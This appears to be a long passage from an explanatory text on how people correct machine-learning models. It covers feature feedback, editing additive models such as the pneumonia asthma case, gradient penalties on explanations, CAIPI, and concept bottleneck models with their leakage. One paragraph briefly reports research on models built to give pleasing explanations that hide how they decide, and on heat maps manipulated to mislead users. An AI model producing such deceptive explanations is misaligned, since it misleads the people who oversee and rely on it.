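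Assuming ten groups is optimistic for some problems. If every example needed its own group, the bound would provide no guarantee. The bound is useful when a compact description exists, such as a decision tree, where each of the m leaves forms a group.

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 words determines which folder a message belongs in. A program that sees only labels can follow the majority of the words that still fit the data. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those words, so the program makes at most ten mistakes, though an unfavourable sequence of messages can force all ten. If the user names the word after the first mistake, the program makes no more. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) proves that the gap can be unlimited by constructing a problem in which a program that receives features makes at most one mistake,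 while no program that receives only labels can guarantee a finite limit.

Dasgupta and colleagues also ran their method on a dataset of 101 animals in seven classes, described by 21 yes-or-no features. A simulated teacher picked its features at random from those that distinguished the two animals. In the run printed in the paper, the program made 14 mistakes and ended with eight rules containing 14 conditions in total. Some rules look odd in isolation. One classifies any animal that isn't aquatic as an insect, which works only because earlier rules have already classified mammals, birds and land reptiles.

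A reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* objected that the method seems to leave the user with all the work of building the model (NIPS, 2018). The user did supply every condition in the final rules, much as a medical expert in the TEIRESIAS session corrected MYCIN by supplying a missing rule. The paper's theory shows how few such contributions can be enough.

### When the user names the wrong feature

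People make mistakes, and a wrong reason can do more damage than a wrong label because the program applies it to many cases. Dasgupta and Sabato allow for a limited number of exceptions, such as a platypus in a lesson on mammals, for which the teacher's answers may be arbitrary. Their algorithm narrows a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature against it more often than exceptions alone could explain, and it deletes rules that accumulate too many conditions.

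This protection raises the number of mistakes that the program might make. With m groups, k exceptions, and at most s exceptions that can produce the same misleading feature against the same rule, the limit is

(m + k) × ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

For ten groups, this gives 110 without exceptions and 375 with k = 5 and s = 1. Waiting for confirmation also conflicts with EluciDebug's principle of always honouring feedback, because a user who said "ignore the sender" would see no change until she repeated it.

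Bar Oz and colleagues found that the difficulty is partly unavoidable. If a program can learn a problem from perfect labels, some method can keep the extra mistakes caused by wrong labels to a share that shrinks toward zero over time. They proved that this does not hold for feature feedback in general, although it does for some problems.

### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

Naming a feature matters most when more data would reinforce the error. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the asthma error that Weld and Bansal cite to a project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the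 chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

A less accurate method revealed the error because it learned readable rules, and the asthma pattern was one of them. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

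The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They still decided not to use the networks, because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could change the asthma weight by hand.

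Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a generalised additive model. Such a model calculates

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

and converts the score into a probability in the same way as the logistic classifier in the previous section. Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives a feature's contribution at each of its values. Their version also had ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which a reader can view as coloured grids. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees.

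The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but now a doctor could see and change it. The baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of dying. If asthma contributed −0.5, the model would predict a 6% chance for an otherwise average patient with asthma, and setting the term to zero would restore the 10%. Because each term averages zero across the training patients, removing one doesn't shift the predictions overall.

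The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for similar reasons. The 1990s project had missed both. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too, and that nobody noticed because the rule-based method had no rules about them.

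Unlike ignoring the sender in the email example, removing asthma should make the model slightly less accurate on test data from the same hospitals, because asthma does predict survival among patients who receive intensive care. The test data therefore can't confirm the repair, and the case for it comes from what doctors know about treatment.

Deleting the asthma feature and retraining could also fail where editing the finished model would succeed. Caruana and colleagues point out that removing a feature and retraining changes the remaining curves, because features are correlated. Wheezing is one of the 46 features, and a retrained model could use it to recover part of the asthma effect. Editing only the asthma curve prevents this, but it doesn't remove any part of the effect that the wheezing curve already captured.

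### Tools for editing the curves

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool that lets people select part of a curve and flatten, smooth or delete it, or force it to rise. The tool shows how each edit affects accuracy overall and for chosen subgroups, and records every change so that users can note their reasons and undo it later.

The researchers used the tool with a physician to edit the same pneumonia model. They set the asthma effect to zero and called this conservative, because asthmatic patients arguably should have a higher risk than average. They also found that the predicted risk of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and that people over 100 appeared about as safe as people 30 years younger. They smoothed the jump and gave people over 100 the same risk as slightly younger patients. The change for people over 100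 reduced overall accuracy by only 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample, two more of whom were now misclassified. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, because women live longer.

Another physician edited a model that predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The edits required medical knowledge as well as readable curves. The model's temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that a child with a high fever wouldn't appear healthier than she was. When smoothing the breathing-rate curve, the physician rejected a straight line because it would have erased a plateau typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment.

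Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model liked it but disagreed about what to edit. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. One participant preferred retraining, which they considered more "objective", and another worried that people could add any relationship they wanted. Wang, Kale and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't rule out harmful or malicious edits.

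Researchers have since edited additive models in other fields. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes changing the curves of features whose physics is well understood, without retraining the whole model. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) discusses similar edits to a model that uses satellite images to detect overshooting tops, which are domes of cloud that rise above the top of a thunderstorm.

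### Features that a user cannot list

A model can have too many terms for a person to inspect. The second model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues recommend sorting the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's prediction, since usually fewer than 100 matter for any patient. A doctor can investigate a particular mistake this way, but a harmful term could go unnoticed until someone examines the case of a patient it affects.

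Single words can also be the wrong units. Kulesza and colleagues asked nine students how a program should label passages of text, and the students often referred to phrases and to connections between passages. A program can't list every possible combination in advance. The email user has a similar difficulty with "look at the topic", because she would have to spell it out as "hockey", "goalie", "playoffs" and so on.

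This approach doesn't work for photographs. A colour image 224 pixels on each side has 150,528 numbers, and an additive model could have a curve for each. No one could use those curves to make the model ignore bird feeders, because a feeder can appear anywhere in the picture and in any colour. Neural networks combine the pixels into activations, which may contain information about feeders, but the activations aren't named. Wang, Kale and colleagues note that people who edit a network's neurons can control only a small part of its behaviour and are likely to cause effects they don't know about.

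The theory of feature feedback has the same limit. It allows infinitely many features, but the program must be able to determine whether each one is present in a new example. For example, telling a program that zebras have stripes helps only if the program can already detect stripes.

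## Can a network be trained to obey a correction to its explanation?

Software can show which parts of a photograph most affected a classifier's answer. The user can mark some of those parts as irrelevant, and further training can push the network to stop using them. Researchers have used this method to stop networks from relying on several spurious features. It works best when the spurious feature occupies a separate part of the image, such as a patch in one corner. However, the training can improve the explanation without correcting the network's mistakes.

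### What a heat map measures

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it affected the output. The simplest kind uses the input gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one input number, such as a pixel's brightness, rose slightly. Computing it for every pixel takes about as long as classifying the image once. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports a time of about 0.00005 seconds for a small image of a digit, compared with 1.5 seconds for LIME, which has to classify many altered copies of the image. The speed matters because the paper's method needs new explanations throughout training.

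In the two-feature email program, the gradient of the score with respect to the sender is the sender's weight, whatever the message. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input and describes only the effect of small changes to that input.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues let a person attach a mask to any training example, with a 1 for each input that should not matter and a 0 for every other input. They then train the network to minimise

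loss = Σ −log(probability of the right class) + λ₁ Σ (mask × input gradient)² + λ₂ Σ (weight)²

The first term is the usual loss. The second adds up the squared input gradients wherever the mask is 1, so it grows when the output is sensitive to something the person has ruled out. These are gradients of the log probabilities, summed over all classes. An example without a mask adds nothing to this term. The third is a standard penalty on large weights. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

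In the earlier example with a prominent sender (s = 2), weights of 1 for the topic and 2 for the sender gave Bob's hockey messages a score of 5. Weights of 5 and 0 would give them the same score, so both solutions fit their labels equally well. If the user masks the sender, each of these messages adds about 3.9 × λ₁ to the loss under the first solution and nothing under the second. Training therefore favours the second, even if the user supplies no messages on which sender and topic disagree. Bob's deadline message then scores −5 and is no longer classified as "sports".

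Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data. That fails here because a network that relies on a spurious feature also scores well on held-out data with the same feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their tests, missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far higher value outweighed the labels, and the network did no better than guessing.

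Their main image test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small grey square added to a random corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images. With the squares masked, it matched the 96% that the same design achieves on unaltered digits.

Another test used tiny coloured images that could be classified equally well by either of two rules: whether the four corner pixels all had the same colour, or whether the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time, but masking the corners made it learn the other one. This took about 1,000 masks, or only 50 when every training batch included some masked examples.

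Ross and colleagues also propose a procedure for cases where nobody can say in advance what the right reasons are. It trains one network, masks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second network under that mask, and repeats. An expert then picks the network whose reasons look best. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy without any masks from a person.

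### Turning a correction back into examples

CAIPI, a method that Teso and Kersting (2018) introduced in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, doesn't need gradients and so works with any classifier. Teso and Kersting call the general approach explanatory interactive learning. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example, typically one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts a label, and LIME marks the parts of the example that mattered most.
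3. The person checks both. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.
4. The program makes copies of the example in which it randomises the marked parts and keeps the label.
5. It adds the example and the copies to the training data and retrains.

For instance, the email program might correctly file one of Bob's hockey messages under "sports" but highlight his name. When the user marks the name as irrelevant, CAIPI adds copies of the message with the sender changed to Alice, Priya and a mailing list, all labelled "sports". It thus turns the correction into examples much like the ones a careful user could have written by hand.

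The method therefore teaches only what its examples show. The copies show that hockey belongs in "sports" without Bob, but they include no message from Bob about anything else. To cover that case, the user would also have to correct the explanation of a work message, so that some of its copies carried Bob's name. Teso and Kersting also allow the program to take replacements from other examples with the same label, which would achieve nothing if every message in "sports" came from Bob.

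A test of the copies used 70,000 small images of clothing, with the same kind of squares in the corners giving away the label. Accuracy on the test images was 48% without corrections, 82% with one randomised copy of every training image, and 85% with three. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. A simulated user supplied the corrections and never missed an irrelevant part, so these figures show what is possible with perfect feedback on every image.

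The effect of corrections also depended on the type of classifier. On the tiny images with two rules, corrections had little effect on a standard linear classifier, which could spread its weights over both rules, but they clearly steered a version designed to use few features.

### Diseased leaves and the gel beneath them

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tried the approach on a real scientific problem, distinguishing healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. They cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on a nutrient gel, and photographed them with an ordinary colour camera and with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths. A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% accuracy, which looked suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had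 visible spots.

The researchers examined the network with Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from the last layer that preserves the layout of the image. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by how strongly the class score responds to it, then adds them up. For infected samples, the heat maps highlighted the gel, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that gel under infected leaves reflected light differently.

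A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the researchers masked everything outside the leaf in every image. They then retrained the network with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, applying it to the layer that Grad-CAM uses rather than to the pixels. After retraining, the heat maps for infected samples highlighted the leaf, often at specific spots.

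To find out whether the network's behaviour had changed as well, they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour.

| Background of the test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original gel | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

An accuracy of 50% is chance in this task, so the uncorrected network had depended heavily on the gel. The corrected network depended on it much less. It was less accurate on the original images, as expected, because the gel still predicted the correct answer there.

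The correction was less successful on the colour photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the data. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour photographs don't record. It is much easier to stop a network from using the wrong evidence when the images contain good evidence it can use instead.

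### Colours that no mask can cover

A mask on the image can't help when the right and wrong reasons occupy the same pixels. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) illustrate this in *Right for the Right Concept* with coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images, and a network reached 100% accuracy on them but only 23% once the colours changed. In their example, the network mistakes a 0 for a 9 because the 0 has the colour of the training 9s. The heat map correctly highlights the digit, so the user has nothing to mark as wrong.

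For a harder test, the researchers built CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes with several solid objects. In one version with three classes, scenes of the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. The researchers corrected an ordinary image network by supplying the outlines of the relevant objects in every training scene. Its heat maps improved, but its test accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%.

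They then built a classifier in two parts. The first part turns a scene into a table of each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and the second chooses the class from the table. An explanation now marks entries in the table, so a user can object to "grey" while accepting "cube". The researchers gave the second part the true rule for each class as feedback.

| Classifier | Correction | Test accuracy, 3 classes | Test accuracy, 7 classes |
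|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | None | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network | Outlines of the relevant objects | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Table of objects | None | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Table of objects | True class rules | 91.3% | 95.0% |

The corrected table-based classifier did best in both versions, but correcting it required a user to state the complete rule for every class, which is demanding. Stammer and colleagues also tried a single instruction for all images, that the colour grey should never matter. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to "ignore the sender". Accuracy on the class with the grey cubes rose from 53% to 84%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the three classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%, so the instruction apparently caused errors on images that had been classified correctly.

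The design also depends on the first part filling in the table correctly. The researchers had trained that part beforehand on scenes with labelled objects, and the need for such training is a demanding requirement for any model that decides through named concepts.

### Editing a graph of visual concepts

In *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) let a person edit a graph of an ordinary trained network's reasoning. Their software cuts the images of a class into patches, groups patches that produce similar activations, and keeps the groups that matter most for the class. These groups are the concepts, and they form the nodes of the graph. The edges record how the concepts depend on each other and where they lie relative to each other.

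A person can add or delete edges, or replace a node with another extracted concept. The software trains a second, smaller network on the edited graphs. It then retrains the original network to imitate the second network on the edited classes and to reproduce its own earlier answers on all the others. Weld and Bansal's imagined dialogue about the fish did not include this last step.

The test involved 30 classes of military and other vehicles, with 70 training and 70 test images each. The network often confused three of the classes, all aircraft carriers. For one of them, the graph included a patch of background, which a person replaced with the "island", the tower on a carrier's deck. After similar edits to the other two, accuracy on the three classes rose from 69% to 74%, 71% to 76% and 59% to 66%. Retraining with unedited graphs brought no improvement. Average accuracy on the other 27 classes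 stayed at about 89%.

The test set was small, so the gains amount to roughly a dozen more correct answers out of 210. He and colleagues also measured only accuracy, which doesn't establish that the retrained network now relies on the island.

### When only the explanation improves

The gradient penalty acts on the explanation, so training can reduce the penalty without removing the dependence the user objected to. Suppose a network passes the sender feature through a steep S-shaped curve that adds 4 to the score for any value above 1 and subtracts 4 for any value below −1. Every message has a sender value of 2 or −2, where the curve is flat. The input gradient and the penalty are therefore zero on every message, yet changing the sender to Bob still adds 8 to the score.

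Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) analyse this weakness in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. In their demonstration, a network trained with the penalty had almost no gradient in the forbidden direction at any training point, but its decision boundary still curved in that direction between the points. A strong general penalty on large weights straightened the boundary, but it also makes the whole network smoother, which limits what the network can learn from the relevant features.

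They suggest changing the masked inputs during training and requiring the right answer anyway:

loss = usual loss + α × (highest loss that any allowed change to the masked inputs can cause)

This tests behaviour directly, provided the allowed changes are large enough. In the S-curve example, the changes would have to move a message from one flat part of the curve to the other. Finding the most harmful change is also difficult. One option is to average over random changes, which resembles CAIPI's randomised copies. Another is to search for a harmful change by following the gradient. A third is to compute a guaranteed upper limit on the loss, but this works well only for small networks.

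Randomly changing the irrelevant inputs becomes less effective as their number grows, because the changes average out. Heo and colleagues prove this for a linear model with one relevant, slightly noisy input and D irrelevant inputs that each match the answer perfectly in training. If the random changes have ten times the variance of the relevant input's noise, the relevant input gets a weight of 10/(D + 10). This weight is one half with ten irrelevant inputs and a tenth with 90. A spurious patch in an image can easily cover more than 90 pixels.

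Combining the two approaches gave the best results, with error rates 20% to 90% lower than those of the best earlier method across four datasets. One dataset consisted of skin photographs in which a patch beside the lesion indicated that the lesion was harmless.

Results also depend on how the software computes the explanation. LIME samples at random, so it can give different explanations of the same prediction. Teso and Kersting therefore ran it ten times and kept the parts it marked most often. Teso and colleagues describe several variants of the penalty that use other explanation methods, and a comparison in which no method did best on every measure.

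Explanations can even be designed to mislead. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) reviews research on models built to produce pleasing explanations that reveal little about how the models decide. Other researchers have changed heat maps at will by altering images imperceptibly. Such manipulation could work on people. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same sequence of predictions under three conditions. Without explanations, 35% believed that the program had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels and 12% when they never did.

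### How many corrections, and on which examples?

Drawing a mask by hand takes much longer than choosing a label, but it takes less work per image when one decision covers many images, as it did for the leaves. Heo and colleagues note that software can generate the masks if the spurious feature is systematic or easy to recognise, and that other researchers have used activation maps to help produce masks for ImageNet. A user with a mask for every training image could erase the marked parts instead of using a penalty, but then every new image would need a mask too. Another reason to prefer a penalty, according to Ross and colleagues, is that people's masks may be imprecise, and erasing would lose whatever they covered by mistake.

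A user can also correct only the explanations she sees. CAIPI usually shows her examples with uncertain predictions, which can hide the program's worst faults. The email program with a prominent sender gives Bob's deadline message a 95% chance of being "sports", so CAIPI would be unlikely to show it to her.

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call this problem narrative bias in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*. They scattered 25 small clusters of red points among blue ones and trained a classifier on a few examples that covered only some of the clusters. The program then kept choosing points to query near the clusters it had already found. Its predictions and explanations near those clusters would soon have looked good to a user, while it confidently classified the undiscovered clusters as blue.

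Their alternative summarises the classifier's behaviour over the whole dataset and lets the user choose the next example. In the email program, such a summary might include a group labelled "from Bob: sports", which would prompt the user to look for Bob's other messages. Popordanoska and colleagues tested the idea only with simulated users on artificial data. They acknowledge that a summary takes more effort to understand than an explanation of a single prediction.

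## Can a model be built to decide through concepts people can name?

A concept bottleneck model scores an input for a list of named properties, such as "black wings", and then chooses a class using only those scores. A person can read the scores and correct any that are wrong. These models are usually somewhat less accurate than ordinary networks, and somebody has to supply and label the concepts. A score can also carry information beyond the named property, in which case correcting it may have little effect or even do harm.

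### Scoring concepts before choosing a class

Earlier programs recognised faces and animals through named attributes, but ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach by resizing one layer of a modern network to hold one number per concept. The layers up to that point form a concept predictor, which turns the input into concept scores. The rest form a final classifier, which turns the scores into a class. Every training example needs a label for its class and one for each concept.

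Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels and the final classifier to the true concepts. The two parts only meet when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then fits the final classifier to the predicted scores, including their errors.
- Joint training fits both parts together by minimising class loss + λ × concept loss. A small λ allows the network to distort the scores in whatever way helps it choose the class.

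Suppose a model of this kind separates scarlet tanagers from northern cardinals, both red birds. A positive total means "tanager". In one photograph of a tanager, glare hides the colour of the wings, so the concept predictor gives "black wings" a score of only 0.1. A person looks at the picture and changes the score to 1.

| Concept | Weight | Score before | Contribution before | Score after | Contribution after |
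|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Crest | −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Orange bill | −2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Baseline | | | −1 | | −1 |
| Total | | | −1.4 | | 2.2 |

The logistic formula from the email example turns these totals into probabilities, so the chance of "tanager" rises from 20% to 90%. The person needed to know only what colour the wings were, not what a tanager looks like.

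### Results on knee X-rays and bird photographs

Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on models that graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. The ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They measured root mean square error, the typical size of a mistake with large mistakes given extra weight. An ordinary network had an error of 0.44, and the joint and sequential bottleneck models did slightly better at 0.42. Replacing two of the ten concept scores with radiologists' values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

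The other task was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Here the bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network, which was wrong on 17.5% of test photographs. The joint model was wrong on 19.9%, and the other two on about 24%. Corrections improved accuracy substantially, but only after several groups of related attributes had been fixed. The researchers picked the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being identified.

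A program supplied all of these corrections from the datasets' labels. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because those results are based on the assumptions that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species have the same attributes.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tests whether the design discourages reliance on spurious features. Birds were cut out of their photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with each species given one type of place in the training images and a different one in the test images. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. The bottleneck helped without anyone having to identify the background as a problem. Many species share concepts such as black wings, so the training images showed black wings against many backgrounds, and the background was a poor guide to the concept.

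### Correcting a score or changing the rule

Setting "black wings" to 1 corrects the result for one photograph but leaves the network unchanged, so the next tanager in the same glare will get 0.1 again. Changing a weight in the final classifier, by contrast, affects every later input.

In an email program with the concepts "about hockey", "about work" and "from Bob", the user could set "about hockey" to 0 for a message that only mentions the rink car park, which would correct that message alone. To carry out "ignore the sender" for later messages too, she would set the weight of "from Bob" to zero, just as an expert could set the asthma term to zero in the pneumonia model.

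The experiments on knees and birds measured only corrections to scores. To change the rule that turns scores into a decision, a person also needs to be able to read the final classifier. The bird model's classifier had a single layer of weights, but the knee model's was a small three-layer network, where no single weight connects bone spurs to the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced that network with a single layer, correcting scores became less effective, and they could not explain why.

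Neither kind of correction repairs the concept predictor, which is an ordinary network and can learn shortcuts. If it computes "about hockey" partly from Bob's name, the sender still affects the folder even when the sender's own weight is zero. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made heat maps for individual concepts in bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. The researchers caution that existing heat-map methods may not suit such models, so the maps suggest but don't prove that the predictors rely on the wrong parts of the image.

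### How a score can carry more than its name

Concept scores are usually probabilities, which contain more detail than a yes or no. Researchers call it leakage when this extra detail helps the final classifier in ways the concept's name doesn't account for.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but they had removed every four and five from the data. The true answer to both concepts was always no, so a classifier relying only on those answers should have been right 50% of the time. They first trained the concept predictor without reference to the task, then trained a classifier on its scores. The classifier was right 69% of the time.

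This works because the score reflects how far a digit is from looking like a four. A 9 might score 0.03 and a 0 might score 0.001. Both mean "not a four", but the difference helps to tell the digits apart. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this into a definition:

leakage = H(class | true concepts) − H(class | true concepts and scores)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the class, in bits. In the digit test, the true concepts leave the full one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd or even, so everything the classifier learned came from leakage.

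Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent quantities, where the class depended on whether at least two were positive. A classifier given the true signs of two of them reached an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck model with only those two concepts reached 0.999, because its scores for those two also carried information about the third.

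Margeloiu and colleagues found something similar on the knee X-rays. They trained models with one concept at a time and compared each with a classifier that used that concept's true value.

| Model with a single concept | Error, across the ten concepts |
|---|---|
| True concept value | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 |

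The jointly trained models did far better than their one concept should have allowed. The joint model's error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so cutting the list to one barely restricted the model.

Leakage makes the explanation misleading. If a high score for "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease, a doctor might conclude that tremors and the disease go together in the data, but the score may predict well because of something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that identifies men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) hold in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that a model is interpretable only if its concepts mean what their names mean to its users.

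Leakage also interferes with correction. Setting a score to 1 removes the hidden information along with the mistake, and the final classifier may never have received a score of exactly 1 in training. Koh and colleagues trained one joint knee model with very little weight on the concept labels, and replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error.

### Attempts to stop leakage

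The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chat-CBM* that this reduced accuracy by two to four percentage points on three image tasks. Rounding also doesn't remove all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about an image.

Another remedy is independent training, which prevents the final classifier from learning from the extra detail in the scores. In the single-concept test it performed about as well as using the true concepts, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest it may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. Koh and colleagues also found that it gave the best results once all the concepts had been corrected. However, it is less accurate before any correction, as the bird results showed.

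*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes part of the problem to incomplete lists of concepts. One response is to give the model an unnamed slot for whatever the list omits. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on their three quantities, the slot didn't reliably pick up the missing one and sometimes held information about the named ones. If a user corrects a named concept, the same information may therefore still reach the decision through the slot. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes designs that try to prevent this by training the slot to hold no information about the named concepts.

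In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues still use probabilities but compute them with Monte Carlo dropout. This method runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and uses the variation in its answers to measure uncertainty. They report that the resulting scores contain no leaked information.

Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so developers can easily miss it. One check is to train a simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted scores. If the classifier trained on the scores does better, the scores contain information that the concepts don't.

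### Concepts taken from a trained model

Many recent bottleneck models get their concepts from a language model, which can propose properties that no photograph shows. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found "warm to the touch" in one such list for skin lesions. Their method, developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, looks for concepts that an ordinary network has already learned:

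1. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, extracts candidate concepts from the trained network.
2. GPT-4.1 names each candidate after seeing ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks whether the concept is present in up to about 1,000 images.
4. The researchers train a new concept predictor on these marks, using the original network's features, and a final classifier in which most weights are zero.

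They retrain in the last step because a name is only a guess about what a direction represents.

They also limited how many concepts a decision uses on average. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight, and they counted the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution, ignoring signs. If the contributions were 5, 3, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the count would be three. They adjusted the final classifier until the count averaged five, though individual decisions can use more.

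| Task | Original network | New method | Best earlier method compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method outperformed competing methods but scored three to seven points lower than the original network. In MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis acknowledges that uninterpretable models still perform better.

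To test for leakage, the researchers replaced the bird concepts with random words. One earlier method looked for each concept only in photographs of the species it was assigned to, which effectively made even a random word another label for that species. With random words, this method came close to the original network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per decision. In the new method, real concepts did better than random words at three to five concepts per decision, but the advantage disappeared at ten or more. Even at low counts, random words did much better than chance, so the limit on concepts per decision reduces leakage without eliminating it.

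A person can read the final weights and see, for example, that the ImageNet model distinguishes a modem from a radio mainly by indicator lights and control knobs. In one skin image, the skin model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and diagnosed a type of skin cancer. Setting that concept's score to zero corrected the diagnosis, but again only for a single image. The researchers say there is still no systematic way to check whether a concept predictor has learned a concept as intended or relies on a spurious feature.

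Automatically naming and marking each concept cost about $0.16, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. However, GPT-4.1 made the marks, and the researchers had no true labels to check them against.

### Correcting the concepts in conversation

Chat-CBM replaces the final classifier with a language model. The concept predictor lists its predicted concepts in words, such as "wing colour: black", and an ordinary bottleneck model proposes a few candidate classes. The language model receives this list, sample lists for each candidate and, optionally, descriptions of the classes, then chooses one of the candidates.

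The user can reply in three ways. In a published example, the system records a black eye and a black bill, and mistakes a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet. The user can correct these concepts by saying that the eye is white and the bill orange-red. She can add a concept that the system has no score for, a feather that arches forward on the head. She can also tell the system to compare the whole list instead of relying on one or two features. Each of these replies leads the system to the right answer.

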